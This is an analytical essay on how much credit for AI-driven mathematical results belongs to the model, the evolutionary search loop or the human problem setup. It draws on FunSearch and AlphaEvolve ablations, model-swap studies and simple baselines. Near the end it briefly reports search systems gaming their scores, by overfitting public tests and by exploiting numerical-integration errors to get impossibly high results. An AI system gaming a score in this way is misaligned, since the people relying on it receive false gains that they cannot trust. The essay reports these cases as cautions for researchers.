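Supporters of the system view also appeal to how people work. A mathematician uses notation that others invented, runs calculations on a computer, talks to colleagues and relies on referees to catch mistakes, yet we still credit her with the theorem. Brown, who otherwise favours the model, makes a version of this argument in the Latent.Space interview. He says humans in caveman times were anatomically identical to us but built no semiconductors, and he attributes the difference to thousands of years of cooperation and competition. He uses the comparison to predict what large populations of AI systems might achieve together. It also implies that when we judge human ability, we usually include what people can do with the help of their civilization.

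In recent collaborations, a person has sometimes acted as both the verifier and the search loop. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT in October 2025 on an optimization question that had been open since 1983. The model kept giving incorrect proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. A proof of a simplified version took about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few days more.

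Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues had a more even exchange with a system built on Google's Gemini. It proved a simple case of their problem so clearly that they saw how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the system filled in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. He first said he would have found the proof with enough time, then said he wasn't sure.

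The comparison shows that depending on help does not cancel credit, but not that all help is alike. A referee normally sees a paper after its author has checked it for errors, whereas AlphaEvolve's evaluator may score thousands of candidates that nobody has screened. If a mathematician sent a journal thousands of mostly wrong proofs until one passed, her colleagues would give much of the credit to the referees. Terence Tao told IBM that AI can generate ideas, but a user needs enough expertise to tell the good ones from the bad. Human authors are normally expected to have that expertise themselves.

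A fair comparison between AI systems and people must also allow both the same help. Olympiad contestants work alone, and Tao objects that an AI system "can think as a crowd" because it can simulate several solvers at once. The objection has less force for research mathematicians, who can draw on many colleagues. Human teams also routinely divide credit, listing some people as authors and thanking others in the acknowledgements. The analogy with human work is therefore no reason to stop asking what each part of the system contributed.

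### What "the system did it" leaves out

An engineer with money for one improvement needs to know whether to buy a better model, redesign the loop or hire a mathematician to write the scoring function. She can't learn this from the statement that the system succeeded. Osmani's own advice also depends on knowing which part failed. He recommends that whenever an agent makes a mistake, its builders engineer a fix so that it never makes that mistake again.

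It is also unclear where the system ends. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided it to valid solutions. In the 67-problem study, preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. Both figures may be right, since a practised user can set up a new problem quickly, but usually only the second is reported alongside a result. "AI discovered it" is the wrong description if the experts are part of the system, and it omits one of the causes if they aren't.

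The most serious difficulty concerns problems that no program can check, because a system's record is little guide to what happens when its verifier no longer applies. In the Kakeya work, moving from three dimensions to four was enough to lose the verifier. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Google's reasoning agent Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. The mathematicians therefore checked the proof by hand.

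Developers set similar limits on their own systems. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. FunSearch's developers exclude theorem proving because they see no way to give partial marks for an unfinished proof. Where such limits apply, a forecast has to rest on knowledge of the system's parts, especially how good the model's unfiltered answers are.

### Where the three views make different predictions

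Each of the three views implies predictions, though its supporters seldom state them. If the surroundings deserve the credit, the model should be replaceable. People who credit the model should expect the surroundings to matter less as models improve. The system view makes a testable claim of its own only if it holds that the parts interact strongly, so that the effect of changing one depends on the others. If each part had much the same effect in every combination, there would be little reason not to divide the credit among them. The table gives each view in a strong form.

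| Change | If the surroundings deserve the credit | If the model deserves the credit | If only the whole does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a weaker model in the same loop | Small loss, which extra calls make up | Large loss, especially on hard problems | Loss depends on the loop and the score |
| Replace the loop with plain sampling, at equal cost and with the same verifier | Large loss | Small loss, which shrinks as models improve | Large loss for some models and problems, none for others |
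| Withhold hints or change how people express and score the problem | Results change greatly | A strong model makes up for a poor setup | The same hint helps some models far more than others |
| Remove the verifier during the run | Few answers that anyone can trust | A strong model still finds and recognizes correct answers | Results depend on what takes over the checking |
| Run several models in several harnesses | The harness explains most of the variation | The models keep their order, and harness effects fade over time | The order of the models changes with the harness |
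| Move to an unfamiliar kind of problem | Success depends on whether people can write a good score | Success depends on the strength of the model | Past success carries over only if the whole arrangement does |

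## What happens to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve when parts are removed

Google DeepMind ran ablations on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve that partly answer whether a weaker model, a simpler loop or a different setup would have done as well. The experiments are small, so how much we can conclude from them depends on exactly what each one removed.

### How FunSearch works, step by step

In a FunSearch run, people write the scoring function and the fixed surrounding program, called the skeleton, and only the priority function evolves. For cap sets, that function begins as a single line that gives every point a priority of zero. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes the cycle that follows:

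1. The system picks one of several islands, which are populations of programs that evolve separately.
2. It draws two programs from that island, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, named as version 0 and version 1, and ends the prompt with the header of version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function on several inputs, such as different dimensions, and combines the results into one score. It discards programs that crash, run too long or build an invalid set.
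5. The remaining programs go into the database with their scores.
6. From time to time the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the surviving islands.

FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups, called islands, to prevent the whole population from converging too early on one mediocre idea. It used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The developers chose a fast model over a slower one with better answers because the method needs a very large number of samples.

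### Removing parts of FunSearch

The developers ran their ablations on the problem of finding large admissible sets, which is related to cap sets but easier for the system. An admissible set specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Each member is a list of n entries, all 0, 1 or 2, with exactly w of them non-zero. No two members may have their non-zero entries in the same w positions, so the set can have at most C(n, w) members. Any three members must also have some position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in any order. I(n, w) denotes an admissible set with the maximum C(n, w) members. The test case was I(15,10), which has 3,003 members.

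The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the results of five runs for each version of the system:

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Nothing | 2 of 5 |
| No merging | Each prompt contained one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| Less diversity | One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
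| No evolution | Every call used the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The model had to write code that lists all the candidates in order | 0 of 5 |
| Different model | StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, replaced Codey | 0 of 5 |
| No language model | Hand-designed random mutations replaced Codey | 0 of 5 |

These counts are weak evidence by themselves. Suppose one of the variants is as good as the full system, and two of their ten runs succeed. Both successes come from the full system in 10 of the 45 possible pairs, so chance alone would produce a result of 2 against 0 about 22% of the time. The average size of the largest set found is more informative because every run contributes to it. The full system also did best on that measure, and the developers single out the skeleton and evolution as especially important.

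Despite its name, the "no skeleton" variant kept part of the human-written program. The model had to order the candidates itself, but a greedy rule still went through the list and added each one that broke no condition. The experiment shows that a small change in how people posed the task made a large difference to the result. Because the greedy rule remained, the experiment doesn't test Davis's claim that people did the harder part by writing the surrounding program.

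All seven versions also searched only among symmetric sets, using the symmetry that Ellenberg had noticed in FunSearch's program for the smaller set I(12,7). Removing this human contribution is an ablation too, and without the symmetry even the full system did not find I(15,10).

FunSearch was less consistent on the original cap set problem, where only 4 of 140 runs, or one in 35, found the set of 512 points in eight dimensions. At that rate, five runs of the complete system would have about a 13.5% chance of finding it, so a five-run ablation would have been almost useless. The developers estimated that one admissible-set run, with about two million samples, cost $800 to $1,400. If a cap set run costs about the same, each success cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average. Other problems were much easier. All 15 runs on admissible sets improved on the earlier lower bound for large cap sets, and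 all 10 runs on packing items into bins beat the two standard rules.

### Replacing the model with random mutations

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence about the model's contribution, because the skeleton, the evaluator and evolution all stayed in place. The random mutations insert a new variable at a random place in the priority function and set it to the result of a randomly chosen operation, such as a product or a logarithm. They also delete each existing operation with probability 0.1, and sometimes swap an operation or one of its inputs for another.

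The developers tuned the mutations in this control so that it could, in principle, reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding operations that they would have had to add by hand. They also let it generate more than 50 million programs, 20 times as many as the 2.5 million in the runs they plotted for comparison. Progress stopped, and every run ended at least 240 members short of the full set. This plateau largely answers the objection that random mutations take little compute and should get a bigger budget. The developers tried only one set of mutations, so a cleverer set might still have done better.

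The developers credit the random mutations' unexpectedly good results to the skeleton and evolution. With a shortfall of 240 from the maximum of 3,003, the best random run may have reached a set with up to 2,763 members, or 92% of the maximum. That percentage isn't the loop's share of the credit, because the skeleton builds a set of some size even from the starting function.

How credit is divided depends heavily on how we measure success. If only a full set counts, Codey with evolution succeeded in 40% of runs, while Codey without evolution and random mutations with evolution never succeeded. Random mutations without evolution would presumably fail too. Neither part then achieves anything alone, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. If we instead count the members of the set, the rest of the system achieves a lot without the model, and the model adds the last members,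 which are the hardest to find.

StarCoder's result favours the view that the particular model is replaceable. StarCoder never found the full set, but its best sets were large enough to beat the earlier bound. The developers conclude that FunSearch works with any model that has learned enough code, though this is tentative because they compared only two models. Together with the random control, StarCoder's result suggests that FunSearch needed a model that could write sensible code, but not an outstanding one.

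The developers also compared FunSearch with CP-SAT, a conventional solver that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. For each size of admissible set, they split the problem into 1,024 cases and ran the solver on each for at least 50 hours. It found I(9,5) but not the next size up, I(10,6). With extra constraints that another researcher had worked out by hand, it reached I(11,7). FunSearch found I(12,7) without such help. The developers say FunSearch did better because they had it search for programs and because people can read those programs and use them to narrow the search. By that account, the setup and the people deserve at least as much credit as the model.

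### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic cycle but gives the model more context and lets it change more code. FunSearch evolves one Python function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any language. Its prompts can include instructions, relevant papers and the results of earlier programs, and a separate process uses the model to improve the prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposes many changes quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposes better ones.

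Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve benefits from larger models, while FunSearch did not. This fits the view that a model's value depends on the system around it. A stronger model may have little chance to use what it knows when FunSearch gives it two short functions, and much more when AlphaEvolve gives it a full program, a problem description and a research paper. No published experiment has tested the same two models in both systems, so this explanation is a guess.

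The fall from millions of samples to thousands is also hard to interpret, because a system that uses more computing on each candidate can need fewer candidates even if the model's proposals are no better. Each FunSearch check must finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. At these limits, a million FunSearch checks would take about 333,000 hours, and 3,000 AlphaEvolve checks would take 300,000. Many mathematical checks are far quicker.

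### Who found the 48-multiplication scheme?

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, shows how the model and the computation each contribute. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

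Schemes like this have an exact mathematical form. The rules of matrix multiplication fit into a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, which for 4×4 matrices measures 16 × 16 × 16. A scheme with R multiplications writes every entry of this tensor as a sum of R products:

T(i, j, k) = u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k).

Each u, v and w is a list of 16 numbers. A scheme with 48 multiplications therefore consists of 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 numbers, which must satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations exactly. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found the first scheme that works for complex numbers and uses fewer than 49 multiplications. An earlier AI system had found a scheme with 47, but that scheme works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

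People supplied a standard program that starts from random numbers and reduces the error in these equations. Their test runs each candidate program from several random starts and records the fewest multiplications achieved and how many starts achieved them. A program that succeeds from more starts scores better, even if it sets no new record.

The model then rewrote the program over 15 mutations. The published changes include the new penalty, the added noise, occasional random replacement of values, and a limit on large entries that rises and falls during the run. The final version also has 11 new adjustable settings and different ranges for two of the old ones. Running the evolved program produced the 2,304 numbers.

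So the model wrote the search method, and numerical optimization used that method to find the scheme. "The model found it" is accurate only in that sense, and is misleading if it suggests that the model worked out the scheme itself. The people who chose the tensor form, the starting program and the test also narrowed the problem to one that this kind of optimization could solve. For some other matrix sizes, the team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program. The 4×4 result came from the simple version, which strengthens the case for crediting the model with the improvements there.

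### AlphaEvolve's ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two tasks, matrix multiplication schemes and the kissing problem. They tried removing evolution, by giving the model the same initial program every time, and removing the explicit problem-specific context from the prompt. On the matrix task they also tried turning off the process that improves the prompts, letting the system evolve only the error function instead of the whole file, and replacing the mixture of models with a single small one. Every variant did worse than the full system, and they conclude that each component significantly improves the results.

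Removing context takes away human input as well as scaffolding. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* explains, the user writes a problem statement in ordinary language, and the system adds it to the prompt to help the model understand the goal. The result with the single error function shows that the freedom to change the rest of the program mattered too. That freedom lets the model use more of its programming knowledge, and people decide whether to allow it when they define the search space.

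Among these ablations, only the small-model result gives evidence about how much the model's strength matters. It is hard to interpret because the full system uses a mixture of models partly to get more varied proposals. Replacing the mixture with one small model reduces both strength and variety, and either could explain the drop in performance.

The experiments also cover only two tasks, with three random seeds each. Novikov and colleagues publish curves averaged over several targets, without a table of the numbers, and the curves don't show whether any reduced version would still have found the 48-multiplication scheme. A single small model did worse on one task, but no experiment replaced the language model altogether, so we don't know how far AlphaEvolve's loop would get with hand-designed mutations.

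Outside developers have since replaced both the model and the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that can use models with freely available parameters. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so Google's particular model and loop were not essential on those five. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered on the other four.

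### Fifteen models in the same loop

A better test of the model's importance is to swap in many models and keep everything else fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, with 15 models on eight tasks. The tasks included planning a short route through 30 or 60 cities, finding an equation that fits some data, and writing a priority function for packing items into bins. Every model started from the same initial solutions and had 30 rounds, with up to 10 new candidates in each. They also recorded the best of 12 answers each model gave without the loop.

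The table shows five of the models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the first two columns average over all the tasks.

| Model | Best of 12 answers | After the loop | Bin packing after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 75.3 | 62.7 |
| Mistral-24B-Instruct | 42.8 | 81.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.0 | 59.3 | 41.0 |

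These results support both sides of the debate. The loop helped every model and narrowed the gap between the best and worst averages from about 35 points to 22. GPT-3.5-turbo in the loop scored higher than GPT-4o without it. But a run in the loop used up to 300 calls and started from a set of valid solutions, so the results don't show how the loop compares with plain sampling given the same number of calls. The remaining gap must come from the models or from chance, since nothing else changed.

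Zhang and colleagues emphasize that models with similar scores outside the loop can reach very different scores inside it. On bin packing, eight models had the same initial score of 31.5 and finished with scores from 48.5 to 92.0. This example probably exaggerates the contrast. The initial prompt included a standard packing rule as an example, and the identical scores suggest that all eight models returned that rule or something equivalent, in which case the first test did not measure how good they were at the task.

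According to the study, the models that did best in the loop made frequent small improvements to the programs they received. Producing more unusual candidates helped only while the search stayed close to solutions that already scored well. This is some evidence against the idea that the model's main role is to supply diverse ideas.

A statistical model with a measure of initial skill and the average size of each change explained about 20% of the variation in final scores. Adding the rate at which a language model improved on its parent programs raised this to 37%. That rate comes from the same runs as the final scores, and a run that keeps improving tends to finish higher, so some correlation between the two is almost guaranteed.

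Zhang and colleagues therefore also intervened directly, pairing models that had similar initial scores but different rates of improvement and letting the weaker improver write a growing share of the candidates. On route planning and bin packing, results fell sharply and steadily as that share grew. The effect was weaker on a third task, writing instructions for summarizing text. This is good evidence that the model matters inside a fixed loop. It is less clear that the rate of improvement is the reason, because the models also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. They attribute the behaviour to the model, prompt and sampling settings together.

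The ranking means little now because most of the models date from 2023 and 2024 and each combination had only two runs. The more lasting finding is that the best model for answering a question once may not be the best one for a search loop. Mistral-24B-Instruct ranked first overall but seventh without the loop.

### New structure or better numbers

None of these experiments shows what kind of improvement the model contributes. A higher score can come from a new algorithm or from changing a constant from 0.15 to 0.12, and conventional software is good at tuning constants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using EvoTrace, a collection of complete records from 121 runs across 16 tasks, five models (including Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve.

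They treat a program as a structure s with adjustable numbers θ. Take a program with structure s₀ from the middle of a run, keep its structure fixed, and let an ordinary optimizer choose the numbers. The best score it can reach is

f_tuned(s₀) = max over θ of f(s₀(θ)).

The tuning gap is the run's final score minus f_tuned(s₀). A large positive gap means later structural changes were probably important. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have done at least as well as continuing the run.

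Pelleriti and colleagues estimated f_tuned for 36 programs from mathematical tasks. In a single call, a language model chose which numbers to adjust and over what ranges. Bayesian optimization, a standard method, then tested 24 settings. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry problem, the run finished with a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. With only 24 trials, the optimizer may well have missed better settings, so the true gaps could be even smaller.

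This reduces the credit that the model deserves for the later part of these runs, where a much simpler tool could have replaced it. It has little bearing on the credit for the earlier part, when a language model wrote the structure that the optimizer later tuned and could not have invented. The test also covers only mathematical tasks in runs of 100 rounds, so it does not show that tuning could have replaced the late stages of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. The 48-multiplication program is a natural candidate for the same test because it has 11 new settings.

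Pelleriti and colleagues also had another language model sort every edit in the records into one or more of nine types. Its labels agreed substantially with a person's independent labels for 200 edits. Number tuning was the most common type. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were less common, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high. Adding or removing an outside software library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but this was the only type for which the automatic labels failed the check against the person's labels. Most edits had several labels, so these figures can't isolate the effect of one kind of change.

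In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The winning program in a mathematical run was usually only six edits away from the starting program, despite about 100 attempts. Most of the other attempts did not contribute to the winning program, which supports the view that selection is essential.

Another experiment suggests that individual breakthroughs depend heavily on what the search puts in the prompt. For 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, the team gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score. The prompt contained earlier programs that were already good, so they accounted for part of that 76%. The remaining 24% may have depended on a lucky sample, which the loop had to identify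 and keep.

Some gains come from overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs for programming contest problems on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a program from ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. Anyone running an ablation with only the public score would credit that false gain to some part of the system.

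### An experiment that could measure the model's share

The missing experiment would vary both the source of the proposals and the type of search. Half the runs would use a current language model and half would use hand-designed mutations. Within each half, some runs would evolve their programs and the rest would always start from the original one. The problem setup and verifier would stay the same. Each group would get the same amount of money rather than the same number of proposals, so the runs using mutations could try more programs because mutations are cheaper.

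The mutations should come from people who have not seen the winning programs, since FunSearch's developers designed theirs with those programs in mind. The same numerical optimizer should also tune the best programs from every group, so that the model gets no credit for work an ordinary optimizer can do. The final scores should come from tests that the search never used. Repeating the experiment with a weaker model and with a second formulation of each problem would show whether the model's effect depends on its strength or on how the problem is formulated.

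Five runs per group would be too few. If a system succeeds in 40% of runs with the model and 10% without it, researchers need about 32 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At FunSearch's prices, four groups of 32 runs would cost roughly $100,000 to $180,000 per problem. The researchers should choose several problems in advance and publish the failures, because one favourable problem could make either the model or the loop look indispensable.

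The results would show how much the model adds with and without evolution. If the two amounts were similar, we could reasonably call that amount the model's share on those problems. If the model added much more with evolution, the experiment would measure the joint gain, but dividing that gain between the model and the loop would still require a convention such as the Shapley value.

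## How much comes from the search algorithm and how much from the way people pose the problem

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did worse without evolution, but those experiments compared each system only with a reduced version of itself. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared complete search systems with two methods that each fit in a single file of code.

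### Two baselines with very little search

*Independent sampling* sends the same prompt to the model many times, runs every program, and keeps the one with the best score. *Sequential conditioned sampling* requests programs in batches of 20. After each batch, it picks three at random from the programs that ran without an error and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next batch. After ten batches, it starts again from the original prompt. Unlike an evolutionary search, it doesn't favour high-scoring programs when choosing what to add to the prompt.

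Each program still does some searching itself. It may run for up to five minutes and can contain its own optimizer, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that is similar to AlphaEvolve and has tens of adjustable settings. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge, and a budget of $20 per problem for model calls. The table shows six of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

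| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
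| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five.

On four problems, sequential sampling also either matched AlphaEvolve or beat it by less than 0.0001. Its lead of 0.00004 in circle packing means little because, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains, AlphaEvolve's team had published a simplified packing with shortened decimals.

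Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so another run could change the count. They tried to give it a fair chance by adjusting some settings, since it was not competitive at its defaults, and by getting help with the runs from Robert Lange, the ShinkaEvolve paper's first author.

The kissing problem is the clearest case where simple methods fell short. AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres, while both baselines stopped at 438. Models tend to write down sphere positions directly, at least in their first answer, instead of extending a known arrangement. ShinkaEvolve placed only 402, so an evolutionary loop was not enough to close the gap on a $20 budget. We can't attribute AlphaEvolve's lead to its loop, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger, and people gave it more expert knowledge.

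The baselines also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming tasks where the best solution is hard to find, each method generated 50 programs per task, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. First attempts in the competitions almost never ran, so the researchers had to add one piece of scaffolding to both baselines, a step in which the model reads the error message and repairs its program.

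These results are a reason to give less credit to the evolutionary loop, but not to the language model, because both baselines use the model for every proposal and keep the same problem setup and verifier. The results fit the prediction that plain sampling falls less far behind evolutionary search as models improve. FunSearch's model wrote only a short function, while Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete optimizer in one answer, which leaves less for the loop to add. The tasks and search spaces also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. To divide the remaining credit between the model and the setup, researchers have to change only one of them.

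### One inequality, several formulations

Gideoni and colleagues did this for the uncertainty inequality, by changing the setup. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves. The function must be even (the same at x and −x), and neither f nor f̂ may be positive at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The problem is to find the largest constant C such that

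A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

for every such f, apart from the function that is zero everywhere. Any particular f gives an upper bound, because C can't be larger than the product for that f. The search therefore looks for functions that make the product small.

No program can search through all functions, so people choose a family. In 2017 the mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger used

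f(x) = [α₀H₀(y) + α₁H₄(y) + α₂H₈(y) + α₃H₁₂(y)] · e^(−πx²), where y = √(2π) · x.

Here Hₙ is the nth Hermite polynomial, a standard polynomial of degree n, and the numbers α can take any values that make f(0) = 0. Every function in this family equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is A(f)².

With only the first two terms, no search is needed. Since H₀ = 1 and H₄(y) = 16y⁴ − 48y² + 12, the condition f(0) = 0 requires α₀ = −12α₁. That makes f a multiple of y²(y² − 3)e^(−πx²), which last changes sign at y² = 3, or x² = 3/(2π), so C is at most about 0.477.

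With four terms, f has four coefficients. The condition at zero removes one, and multiplying f by a positive number doesn't affect where it changes sign, so only two numbers are free. In such a small space, a competent optimizer should get close to the best possible result. The mathematicians had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then extended the family to eight terms, which leaves six free numbers. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the usual leading coefficient of Hₙ, 2ⁿ, had made calculations with the higher terms unstable. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the gain from automated search in the original family. None of the methods could have made this change, because the scoring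 code fixed the family.

However, 0.3482 is not a record, because an earlier paper had already reached 0.32831 with a different family, based on Laguerre polynomials, in which the search chooses where the function touches zero without crossing it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve, when given this family, matched that figure with six such points and reached 0.321591 with twelve. Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have announced a bound of 0.3102, and the form of their solution suggests that AlphaEvolve might need another setup to find it. These figures strengthen the case for crediting the formulation, since AlphaEvolve gained about 150 times as much from the new family as it had in the old one.

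It is less clear how far this applies to other problems. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that for mathematical bounds the search space matters far more than the search algorithm, but they enlarged the search space only for the uncertainty inequality and made it smaller for three other problems. When they limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, for example, every method found a total of 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the limit. A smaller space can't contain a better solution and is easier to search thoroughly, so it is not surprising that the methods agreed. In the kissing problem, the methods were clearly still far from the best possible result.

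A longer search can also make a large difference, as it did for the second autocorrelation inequality. This problem concerns how closely a non-negative function, combined with itself by convolution, can resemble a flat block. AlphaEvolve scored 0.8962 in a quick experiment with step functions. After two other researchers reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, AlphaEvolve's users ran their experiment for longer. Within a few hours AlphaEvolve had also found that gradient-based methods work well, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The gain came from using more compute within the same broad family of functions, and it does not show that evolution would beat plain sampling with the same compute.

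### Hints and expert advice

People can also help a search by telling it where to look. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, advises using circles of different sizes with larger ones near the centre, and names a suitable software library. With this prompt, the system found its best packing in three of three runs. With a prompt containing minimal expert knowledge, it did so in one of three. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, because if the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still split this way 20% of the time.

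The value of a hint depends partly on the search method. The same expert prompt lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling and from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct their own system's usual mistakes. But in an earlier version of the study, independent sampling found the best packing within 1,000 samples when the researchers gave it a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly.

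*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports several direct comparisons using AlphaEvolve. In the difference-basis problem, the aim is to find a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 on its own. The mathematicians then chose a classical construction called a Singer difference set and showed AlphaEvolve code for it. Starting from that construction, AlphaEvolve lowered the record to 2.6390.

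Another problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any d, the running sum of every dth term stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve reached length 200 before its progress slowed. When the mathematicians advised it to try sequences with a multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time, still far short of the maximum possible length of 1,160.

Sometimes a hint helped even though it contained no method. For Nikodym sets, a relative of the Kakeya sets discussed earlier, AlphaEvolve first found planar sets of size q² − O(q log q), where q is the number of elements in the underlying number system. The mathematicians then told it that a set of about q² − q^(3/2) was possible, which is smaller for large q. AlphaEvolve immediately made progress of that order and eventually found several sets of the stated size. The formula may have helped the model recall a published construction,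 or it may have kept the search from stopping at a weaker result. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The mathematicians also tried hiding the name of the problem. In one experiment, related to the distribution of prime numbers, they told AlphaEvolve only that the scoring function had something to do with number theory. It still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field, as important, though its bound of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 that mathematicians had reached by the same general method. The model's knowledge therefore helped even without a problem statement, which counts against a general version of Davis's claim that such a model works blind.

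### Successes and failures across 67 problems

AlphaEvolve did not always need expert advice. In one problem that compares how many distinct sums and differences a set of integers can produce, it raised the lower bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 without any hints. In a closely related problem, it reached only about 1.21 after a few hours and missed a known construction that gives 1.2715. In the Heilbronn problem, which involves spreading points within a shape, it beat no records for the square, although it set new ones for some other shapes.

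In one case, people posed the problem and explained the result, but the search provided the evidence that their initial belief was wrong. Mathematicians thought they had a complete description of the constants for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm it. The results implied that more constants were possible. The mathematicians found that they had overlooked a consequence of their own condition that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

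AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to several well-known conjectures. This is weak evidence about its ability, because the conjectures may be true and so have no counterexamples.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also has some evidence that extra calls to a weaker model can replace a better model on some problems but not others. On the first autocorrelation inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 times as much per unit of input and 30 times as much per unit of output. Using the cheap model across many runs was the most economical way to beat the published bound, and the model calls cost only a few dollars. But on the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions.

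### When the score rewards the wrong thing

A search finds whatever scores well, which may not be what people intended. In the first problem the mathematicians tried, they let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated its score by numerical integration. It always ended up proposing highly irregular functions whose scores were impossibly high because of errors in the estimate. The mathematicians say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which would shrink the search space and so make the score more trustworthy.

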